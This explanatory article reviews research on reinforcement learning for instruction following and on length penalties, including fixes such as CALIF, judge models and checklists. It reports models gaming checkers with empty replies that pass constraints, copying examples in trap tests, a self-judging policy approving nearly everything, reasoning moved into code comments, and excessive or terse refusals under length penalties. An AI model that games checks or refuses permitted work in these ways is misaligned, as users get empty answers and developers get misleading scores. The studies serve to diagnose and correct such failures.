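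By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on IFEval's 25 types of condition. They wrote a test, IFBench, which combines 58 new types with 300 requests from real chatbot users. One condition requires two statements for every question, and others involve counting or copying parts of the prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored well on IFEval, scored below 50% on IFBench.

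The same team wrote 29 more types of condition for training, called IFTrain. They used GRPO to train the preference-tuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, rewarding it for meeting conditions from both IFTrain and IFEval. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Training on prompts with up to five or six conditions worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither test uses more than three.

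However, the model's general chat ability got worse, and its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues show one reply to a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The prompt also required certain keywords, at least six highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the question.

### Full marks for "No. 0 1 2 3 4"

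Frontier models do this too. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) scored replies to IFBench prompts on constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction was the share of prompts on which the reply met the constraints under the loose check. For response quality, language models rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the request, leaving the constraints aside.

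DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one of the requests with a substantial explanation when no condition was attached, and the judges rated that answer 9.33. When the same request came with a condition to include exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" instead of explaining. That reply passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern across frontier models, using average ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models answered plain requests well but did worse when the prompt included a constraint. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses, and quality dropped most for the models that satisfied the most. Artificial Analysis, a widely used source of model comparisons, measures instruction-following only with the IFBench check, so a model can move up its ranking by giving emptier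 answers.

Part of the loss in quality is unavoidable. A one-sentence summary will suffer if each word has to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The judges also rated each reply without considering the condition, so they may have marked down oddities that the condition required. But an explanation with five numbers in it isn't hard to write, so neither reason excuses DeepSeek's reply.

To see whether training causes the problem, Yoon and colleagues compared public checkpoints of three OLMo 3 models after DPO and again after RLVR. In all three models, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell after RLVR. This rules out differences in earlier training as the cause, but the RLVR stage also included tasks without checkable instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction reward.

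Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain alone. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median reply to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5; by step 390, the median was 18. Some replies during training contained only the required words, and later ones had empty headings or one phrase repeated many times. So a reward can make a model extremely terse even without a length penalty.

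### What the check leaves out

Bayes' rule shows what is missing from the reward. Write x for the request, c for the conditions and y for the reply:

P(y | x, c) = P(c | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(c | x)

The left-hand side is the probability of a reply, given both the request and the conditions. The denominator is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which reply is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms:

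log P(y | x, c) = log P(c | x, y) + log P(y | x) + a constant

The first term depends on whether the reply fits the conditions, and the second on how likely the reply is as an answer to the request alone. The verifier measures only the first. The considerate pancake reply and "1 2 3 4 5" both fit the condition, so their first terms are equal and they earn the same reward, even though "1 2 3 4 5" is a far less likely answer to a question about flour.

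In theory, the KL penalty limits the damage, because the optimal policy keeps the original relative odds of the replies that pass. But empty replies pass more often, since a short reply has fewer chances to break a rule, so their share grows as training removes the failures. The share of curt replies grew in the same way when they were more often correct. If 10% of a policy's replies are empty, and 90% of the empty replies pass but only 20% of the full answers do, removing the failures leaves a third of the replies empty.

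Yoon and colleagues found worse damage in practice when they trained several small models on the verifier reward. On prompts that a model passed both before and after training, the quality of its replies fell by an average of 1.26 points, so training had done more than remove failing replies. In one case, the user asked what a Python function does and added that no word should appear more than five times. The original model passed with an explanation of the function, while the trained model passed with the single word "config".

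### CALIF's three reward regions

The missing term can be restored by rewarding replies that are likely under the reference policy given the request alone. Yoon and colleagues measured this likelihood as the average log-probability per token, so that a reply doesn't lose points merely for being long. When they added it directly to the reward, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and reply quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with the verifier reward alone.

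Their method, CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), therefore rewards likelihoods within a range instead of the highest possible likelihood. Before training, the reference policy writes two replies for each prompt, one to the request with its conditions and one to the request alone. The developer then calculates how likely each reply is as an answer to the request alone. The likelihood of the first reply becomes the lower bound of the range, and the likelihood of the second becomes the upper bound.

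Suppose the bounds for a prompt are −2.0 and −1.0, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 14% and 37%. With the bonus of 0.1 that Yoon and colleagues used, the rewards are:

| Average log-probability of the reply | All conditions met | Half met | None met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2.0: may not answer the request | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From −2.0 to −1.0: the desired region | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
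| Above −1.0: suspiciously predictable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bare list of required words at −5.0 still earns 1, but a proper answer at −1.5 that meets the same conditions earns 1.1. A repetitive reply at −0.6 earns nothing, even if it meets every condition. If the lower bound is above the upper bound for a prompt, CALIF gives no bonus and enforces only the upper bound.

The effect of the bonus depends on the other rollouts in the group. If all four rollouts meet the condition and only one earns the bonus, training strongly favours that reply and discourages the empty ones, as with the bonus for manner in the first section. But if one good answer and one empty answer pass while two good answers fail, the rewards are 1.1, 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1.09, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00. Training then reinforces the empty answer almost as strongly as the good one that passed. The bonus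 therefore has the most effect on prompts where the policy already passes often.

CALIF adds little compute because it reuses the copy of the reference policy that the KL penalty already requires. It needs no additional model and at most one more pass over each rollout.

### What CALIF gains and gives up

Yoon and colleagues tested five set-ups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO. The table shows the averages on IFBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol judged quality.

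| Training | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Constraint satisfaction is about 10 points lower with CALIF than with the verifier reward alone, a loss of more than half of what the verifier reward gained. Many of those extra passes came with worse replies, though. On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier reward alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. When the judge compared replies from the two methods side by side, CALIF won 78% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

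CALIF also did better than the verifier reward alone on three tests graded against written criteria instead of by programs. It improved 40 of the 45 scores, while the verifier reward alone improved 14. The verifier reward beat CALIF on four scores, all for format, the skill closest to what the verifiers check. For extracting data from forms, where format matters more than prose, the verifier reward alone may still be the better choice.

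A stronger KL penalty wasn't a good substitute. On Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to bring quality back to its original 3.98 raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF reached 28.78 with a quality of 4.01. Both bounds were necessary. Quality fell to 2.16 without the lower bound and to 3.51 without the upper one.

These results come from models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, whose answers averaged less than 5 out of 10 before training, so it is unknown whether CALIF would fix DeepSeek V4 Pro. The quality scores came from a language model, and such models may favour long replies. On Qwen3-1.7B, replies averaged 550 tokens with CALIF and 152 with the verifier reward. Length may therefore explain some of the difference in ratings, but not all of it, because a reply like "config" is useless.

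A likely reply can also be a bad one. A fluent reply that tells the cook to use 1,200 g of flour could fall inside the desired region. CALIF also depends on the reference policy already answering requests well, because it rewards replies that resemble that policy's usual ones. If the reference policy is curt, training with CALIF will probably produce curt replies too.

### Asking another model whether the reply answers the request

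Other repairs use a second model to judge the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues added an ordinary preference reward model. A reply that meets at least one condition earns an extra point if the reward model scores it above 7, roughly that model's average, and loses half a point otherwise. A reply that meets no condition gets nothing, however good it is.

This brought AlpacaEval 2 back up to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. But IFBench rose only from 25.5 before training to 30, compared with 44.6 for the verifier reward alone, so about three quarters of the verifier's gain was lost. The two runs used different numbers of rollouts per prompt, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The developer also has to run the reward model on the passing replies, and the policy may pick up that model's biases, such as a preference for length.

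Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, ask a judge the narrower question of whether the reply does what the user wanted. A reply earns a reward of 1 if it passes this and every other check, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score rose from 72.6 to 83.7, and its average on 12 general benchmarks hardly changed.

They also wrote trap instructions to measure cheating. One asks for the title of a blog post in double angle brackets and shows "title" in brackets as an example. A model that cheats copies the example. The intent check reduced the share of traps the model fell for from 14.5% to 7.6%. With simple scripts as the only reward, that share peaked at 66%. Without the intent check, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval but fell for many more traps, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have picked the worse reward.

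Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the traps out of the reward, because a policy that trains on a test can learn to cheat on that test too. Any developer can do the same with any reward, and it takes only the time needed to write and run the traps. The intent check requires a judge call for each rollout. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced cheating nearly as much as the larger one, but when Qwen2.5-7B had a judge of its own size, its general average fell from 67.0 to 64.7.

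*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge conditions on style and content. Each check gives a result of 0 or 1, and the reward is the average of the two. Training the SFT version of Tülu 3 this way raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. The AlpacaEval gain is encouraging, but a model without preference tuning has a lot of room to improve at chat. A small model fine-tuned on R1's output gained almost as much on IFEval, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

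The code checks and the judge both contributed. Training with code checks alone reached only 74.7 on IFEval, although the comparison is a little unfair because 78% of the conditions in the training data needed a judge. When QwQ-32B judged everything, including word counts, the score was 81.7.

The judge was expensive. It occupied eight GPUs and took about three minutes per batch, or 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues then trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to imitate it. The smaller judge needed one GPU and two minutes per batch, and the resulting model scored 80.0. (Their pilot tests use another benchmark with the name IFBench, which has nothing to do with the one above.)

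Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a judge by giving the same 0.1 bonus to replies that the judge rated above its average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Tülu 3 scored 5.43 on quality and 26.9 on constraint satisfaction, compared with 5.23 and 29.8 with CALIF. On Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the judge again gave higher quality and lower constraint satisfaction. The judge had the same scoring instructions as the final test, which probably raised the quality scores of the models trained with it. On this evidence, a developer who can't afford a judge doesn't lose much by using CALIF.

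### Turning the request into a checklist

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each prompt into a list of yes-or-no requirements before training. During training, a judge model checks each response against the list, and the reward is the share of requirements the judge marks as met. With DeepSeek-R1 writing the lists and GPT-OSS-120B judging, this method, called Soft-RLVR, raised the IFEval score of Cohere's Command R7B from 73.9 to 85.0. Training with exact checking programs instead raised the score to 88.9, but most real requests don't have such programs.

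Judges are more accurate when they check one requirement at a time. GPT-OSS-120B recognised 86% of met requirements when it judged them separately, but only 55% of fully correct replies when it judged each reply as a whole. It caught about 71% of failures either way. Averaging the separate verdicts also reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 0.25, while the average of K independent verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), which is 0.05 for five verdicts. Real errors are rarely independent, so the actual improvement will be smaller.

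The drawback is that a reply meeting two of three requirements earns partial credit of 0.67, even if the third was the whole point of the request. Dash and colleagues show that a longer list doesn't fix this if the items are poorly chosen or the judge is too lenient.

Their main test, IFEval, can't show whether the checklists prevent empty answers because, like the verifier reward, it doesn't check whether a reply answers the request. In one comparison, they replaced the generated lists with the exact conditions from the training data. After 200 training steps, the IFEval score was 86.6, compared with 84.0 for the generated lists, even though the exact conditions don't cover whether the reply answers the request.

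Dash and colleagues also tried having the policy judge its own replies, to avoid running a separate judge. Without safeguards, the model learned to approve nearly everything, and its IFEval score dropped from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. They prevented this collapse by also training the model on labelled judgements and penalising excessive approval, but the best such run reached only 77.0.

### How the rewards rank an honest miss

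Users would usually prefer a good answer that breaks a minor condition to an empty one that meets it. The table shows how each reward scores three replies to the pancake prompt, which requires exactly five numbers. This assumes that every judge is accurate and that only the good answers fall within CALIF's desired region. For VerIF and Soft-RLVR, it also assumes that the only judged requirement is that the reply gives the right amount of flour.

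| Reward | Good answer, five numbers | "1 2 3 4 5" | Good answer, six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CALIF | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Verifier and preference reward | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| IFDecorator | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| VerIF | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft-RLVR, one item for the request | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft-RLVR, four items for the request | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Every repair ranks the first reply above the second. But CALIF and the preference reward still rank the empty answer above the honest miss, and IFDecorator, VerIF and the short checklist rank the two equally. Only the last row matches the cook's ranking. Its four items could cover the flour, the eggs, the arithmetic and reassurance. A developer can make a table like this for a few typical prompts before spending anything on training.

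Goldstein and colleagues built a training set, LIFT-Train, on much the same principle. The model drafts a document from an outline, and each section has its own requirements. A section on the history of the ice hockey championships might have to cover their origins and importance, be in German and use the word "tournament" three times. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward. The rest depends on the sections' requirements, most of which concern content, so a reply with the right format but no substance earns almost no reward.

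With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B didn't collapse into very short replies. The change in score after 180 steps shows what each training set taught it:

| Test | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

The differences are small on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, whose criteria also cover the content of the answer, and the model learned almost nothing from LIFT-Train about the unusual conditions in IFBench. The stronger evidence is that replies stayed at a healthy length after training on LIFT-Train. The two training sets also differ in their topics and prompts, but a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, which looks more like IFTrain, didn't cause a collapse in length either. The judge for the content requirements had an F1 score of 0.73 against human ratings, where 1 would be complete agreement.

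A mixture of checkable and judged requirements has also worked in a full post-training programme. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a stage with 14,000 single prompts, each with two to six conditions that code can check, and 13,000 longer conversations. In the conversations, code checks some criteria and a judge checks the rest, such as whether the model still avoids shellfish several turns after the user mentioned an allergy. The developers also removed some cases where the right response was to decline, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse too often.

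During this stage, the IFBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 and the AdvancedIF score from 45.5 to 62.9. Replies, which were probably mostly reasoning, shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. Shorter replies don't necessarily mean emptier answers, since a model that answered like "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would be unlikely to gain 17 points on AdvancedIF.

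## Charging the model for length

A length penalty is the most direct way to make a model terse through its reward, because it is meant to shorten replies. A reward for checkable instructions can also shorten them as an unintended side effect.

Developers add a length penalty mainly to save money and time. Every token takes computation, and users wait while a reasoning model writes thousands of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI saw responses grow considerably while it trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people often dislike the extra text. A penalty also discourages padding, such as stating the conclusion three times.

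*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes most of these penalties with two parts, a task reward and a length term:

reward = task reward + λ × length term

The length term falls as the response grows, and λ sets its weight. In the simplest version, the developer deducts nothing up to a fixed threshold, such as 4,000 tokens, and beyond it deducts either a constant or an amount that grows with length. Other versions compare each response's length with the rest of its group. The developer also has to decide which text counts towards the length and whether the penalty applies to wrong answers.

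### Composer 2 and the final message

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It wanted its model Composer 2 to finish easy requests quickly but think for longer on hard ones. Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, gives the penalty as:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures the effort in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With q at 0 the formula reduces to C(x) = x, an ordinary linear charge. A higher q bends the curve more, and a higher k makes it bend sooner. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, it becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1):

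| Effort so far (x) | Total charge | Charge per further unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

Cursor reasons that users notice every extra step in a task that needs only a few tool calls, but hardly notice one more among hundreds. Under the penalty, the model also learned to make several tool calls at once, which saves turns without leaving anything out.

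The penalty depends on x, a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. Because x includes the final message, which is the part the user reads, the penalty can shorten the explanation as well as the work behind it.

The curve also penalizes a summary more after a short task. Suppose a summary adds 2 units to x. After 1 unit of work, it raises the penalty from 0.83 to 2, an increase of 1.17. After 97 units, it raises the penalty from 17.8 to 18, an increase of 0.2, or about a sixth as much. Cursor also rewards communication separately, which may offset this.

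If a developer penalizes only thinking tokens, the policy can get a higher reward by moving its reasoning elsewhere in the output, which is a reason to count other tokens too. Cursor saw Composer 2 start to leave long chains of thought in code comments, although Cursor doesn't attribute this to the length penalty.

### Charging right and wrong answers

Kimi k1.5's penalty compares responses to the same prompt. Its length term for a correct response is:

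0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The length term is +0.5 for the shortest response in the group and −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response gets this term only when it is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. Moonshot trained without the penalty at first because it could slow early learning, and added it later.

Four rollouts for the pancake prompt might be the curt reply (5 tokens), a plain correct one (25), the considerate one (45) and a wrong one (35). With the length term weighted at 0.4, their rewards are 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and −0.1, which GRPO converts to advantages of +0.96, +0.55, +0.15 and −1.66. Training still reinforces the considerate reply, but much less than the curt one.

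Now suppose the model improves and the 35-token reply is correct too. The rewards become 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9, and the considerate reply's result drops to −1.18. Training now makes that reply less likely, although the reply itself hasn't changed. When every answer is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference. Cursor dropped the division for Composer 2 for this reason. Without it, the considerate reply's result would be −0.175, so training would still make the reply less likely, but the effect would be much weaker.

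A penalty based on the group also lets the policy keep increasing its reward by shortening its replies, even after it has removed all the padding. If the four replies had between 40 and 45 tokens, the longest would still get −0.5.

Other developers spare wrong answers altogether. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that compares lengths only among correct responses, and says it keeps accuracy higher than Kimi k1.5's penalty does. One version of this reward is:

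reward = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 or 0, σ is the logistic function, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a response's length exceeds the average for the correct responses. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length.

The table compares six rewards, using a weight of 0.4 wherever the formula has one. "Short" means the shortest response in its group and within the target length, if there is one, and "long" means the longest and over the target. For the reward that compares only correct answers, the group contains one short and one long correct response.

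| Reward | Short, correct | Long, correct | Short, wrong | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation: full reward only within the target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser: bonus for a correct answer within the target | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Laser-D: the same, plus a bonus for long wrong answers | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Comparison among correct answers only | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
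| Kimi K3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Laser-D's bonus for long wrong answers is meant to encourage the model to keep exploring when it hasn't found the solution. Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, has the harshest rule. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, any response over its token budget scores −1 on simple checkable tasks, so a wrong answer within the budget scores higher than a correct one that exceeds it.

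### How short reasoning can get before it fails

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu et al., 2026) compared several of these rewards by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, a limit of 16,000 tokens and a target of 4,000. In every run, responses first shrank quickly, for example from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. Their length then settled, and accuracy rose or recovered as the model learned to work within it.

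The best reward depended on the token limit at test time. When Wu and colleagues cut responses off at 2,000 tokens, Kimi k1.5's penalty did best. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, accuracy under that penalty stagnated or collapsed, while accuracy under Laser fell at first and then recovered. A developer who tested only at 2,000 tokens would have picked the reward that most harmed the model's ability to solve long problems. Training on maths with these rewards also shortened responses to coding problems, which the training data didn't include.

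The difficulty of the training prompts also mattered. Wu and colleagues split them by whether the model solved them in more than half of its attempts. Training on the easier prompts worked about as well as training on the full set, even for competition problems. Training on the harder ones made response length collapse and accuracy fall. When correct answers are rare, the policy gets much more information about how to shorten its responses than about how to make them correct.

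In one example, the problem is to find the area covered by a disc of radius 1 as its centre moves along a line of length 5. The answer is 10 + π, or about 13. The model trained on hard prompts gave a brief, orderly solution that would look confident to a reader, but it counted only the disc itself and answered 3. The model had also stopped double-checking its work.

Leaving wrong answers out of training is much riskier than exempting them from the length penalty. In one run, Wu and colleagues ignored every incorrect rollout, so training compared only short correct answers with long correct ones. After about 400 steps, the model stopped reasoning and wrote very short responses. Wrong answers need to stay in training with a score of 0 so that the model can still learn the difference between right and wrong.

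Wu and colleagues got the best compromise in their study by stopping every rollout at the 4,000-token target, with no separate penalty. Fu and colleagues' experiment with the same starting model also favoured a limit of about 4,000 tokens, in their case as a compromise between maths and instruction-following.

They then applied their recipe to six Qwen3 models, using easy prompts, 24 rollouts per prompt and a length limit suited to each model. The table shows results on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME competition, with eight attempts per problem.

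| Model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
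| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |

Responses became 23–47% shorter, and average accuracy stayed the same or improved. The share of problems solved at least once fell for the last three models, but only by one or two problems each. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from the extra maths training, since the table compares each model with its original version rather than with a run that had no length limit.

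*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* supports moderation. Across several base models and length-control methods, accuracy in maths and coding peaked at an intermediate length. But the accuracy of each model's most common answer kept rising with length. Longer reasoning can therefore improve the most common answer without making a single response more likely to be right.

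### Penalties that depend on the problem or the user

A single length target is too generous for simple problems and too strict for hard ones. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, the base model for Cursor's Composer 2, with Toggle, which sets a separate token budget for each problem. Raschka explains that Moonshot bases the budget on the lengths of the model's own correct responses and applies it only once average accuracy on that problem passes a threshold. Training also alternates between phases with and without the budget, so that the model keeps its ability to use more tokens. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, Toggle cut tokens by 25–30% with little change in benchmark scores.

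Other developers let the user choose the effort level. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes an effort value between 0 and 1 in its system message. During reinforcement learning, the lab penalized each token more heavily when the value was lower. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 with different length penalties and context windows, then combined them in one model. Moonshot did something similar for K3's three effort levels.

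These settings explain why one model can seem terse to one user and long-winded to another. They mostly target reasoning, but if the length penalty applies to the whole response, a user who chooses low effort to save time may also get a less detailed explanation.

### Shorter replies and more confident mistakes

Most research on length penalties uses maths problems and measures the whole response. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a penalty in ordinary preference training instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on chat prompts, and a reward model scored each reply. The full reward was:

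reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

They did twelve runs, four random seeds each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The two nonzero settings penalize length heavily. At λ = 4, the 40 extra tokens in the considerate pancake reply lower its reward by 1.6. By the preference formula, the reward model would have to predict that 83% of raters prefer the considerate reply to the curt one for the two to earn equal reward. At λ = 8, it would have to predict 96%.

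The table shows averages over the four seeds. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA has factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
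| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers rated above wrong ones (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

AUROC is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. At λ = 8, replies were 17% shorter than without the penalty, and TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower. Preference training alone changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only reply length and MMLU would have missed it.

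Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the length penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. The gap widened mostly because the model gave more wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that when a developer suppresses one shortcut to a high score, the model learns another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower, as Fein and colleagues found. But the experiment doesn't directly test this explanation, which accounts better for the rise in confidence than for the loss of factual accuracy.

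The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 were within or close to what chance could produce. Lamparth and colleagues used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. They also didn't count refusals, which could have lowered accuracy. Their result shows that a strong penalty can do this kind of harm, but a milder one may not.

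A length penalty may also encourage refusals, which are usually short. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with a similar penalty began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. If this is common, a length penalty could make a model uncooperative as well as terse. However, Miao and colleagues gave only examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised model.

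A length penalty could favour agreement, since it takes more words to explain tactfully why someone is at fault. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. For the same model and prompt, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the GRPO runs, however, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned showed no clear trend.

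### Shortcuts without a colder tone

A gentler penalty had milder effects in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of a two-week research project. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on maths using the formula above that compares only correct answers, and the penalty counted the length of both the reasoning and the reply. The strongest runs cut output to about 15% of its original length without hurting performance on competition maths.

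To see whether the penalty affected conversation, the researchers compared how a model trained with it and one trained without it replied to 100 real chat prompts. A judge that read only the final replies found no meaningful difference in hostile or crude tone, confusion, made-up facts or the amount of information. With 100 prompts, a fault that appeared in 10% of replies would have had to rise or fall by about 8 percentage points to stand out from chance, so the comparison could have missed smaller changes.

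This contrasts with the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, perhaps partly because the two penalties applied to different kinds of text. Most tokens in a maths response are reasoning, so a policy can shorten the response a lot without changing the reply. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes no separate reasoning, so every token it cut came from text that the user would read.

With the length penalty, all three models tested refused tersely more often and explained their refusals less often on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Overall refusal rates changed only slightly, and not always in the same direction. None of the training prompts involved a refusal, so the brevity carried over from maths training.

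The models also took shortcuts. Given a text of 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, the original Qwen3-4B counted the mistakes correctly 94% of the time by going through the text word by word. After training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. Prompting it to work step by step restored the word-by-word method.

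In another test, the model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete program. The penalised model made the change but often left out the unchanged methods that came after it, so a user who pasted the result into a project would have a broken program. When the experimenters reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, the model included that method and performance recovered.

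When a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, models penalised for length cited the hint as their reason more often, even though their reasoning was shorter. About 59% of the increase remained after the experimenters controlled for the change in length, and they couldn't explain why.

### Whether length penalties cause shorthand

Some reasoning models drop articles, use familiar words in strange ways or repeat odd phrases while they think. A popular explanation is that length penalties encourage the model to pack more meaning into each token. The shorthand Anthropic reports in Fable 5 after long runs looks like an example, but Anthropic hasn't said a length penalty caused it.

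One small, informal experiment tested a prediction of this theory. If each token carries more information, the text should have higher entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is a token's share of the text, and the sum covers every distinct token. A text made up of four equally common tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the entropy is 1.36 bits.

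The result was the opposite of the prediction. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's reasoning had about 0.7 bits less entropy than the reasoning of an instruction-tuned version told to think before answering. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also had lower entropy than ordinary answers.

The result is weak evidence against the theory. This measure ignores word order, so it gives only an upper limit on how much information a text carries. Ordinary answers also contain varied adjectives that raise entropy without adding much meaning. Training might remove these adjectives first, which would lower entropy, and compress the remaining language only later. Testing this would require checkpoints from throughout a run, which the experiment didn't have. The experiment also didn't compare runs with and without a length penalty.

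Wu and colleagues' examples fit the idea that models drop decorative text first. Before training, their model wrote "Hmm" and "Let me think", restated the problem and spelled out simple arithmetic. After training, it went straight to formulas, and its reasoning was dense and formal but still readable.

Strange language may have causes other than length penalties. Commenters on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* by 1a3orn (2025) argue that RLVR produces odd language unless something in training counteracts it. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages even though it was trained without a length penalty. Some researchers accept that penalties compress language but consider drift in the meaning of words a harder problem for reading the reasoning. They also suspect that safety training on OpenAI's o3 caused many of its repeated phrases, because samples from before that training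 look less degenerate. Others point out that some heavily trained reasoning models still write grammatically.

A length penalty is therefore a likely cause of missing filler and a possible cause of shorthand, but strange language can appear without one.

### Shortening a reply without removing what the reader needs

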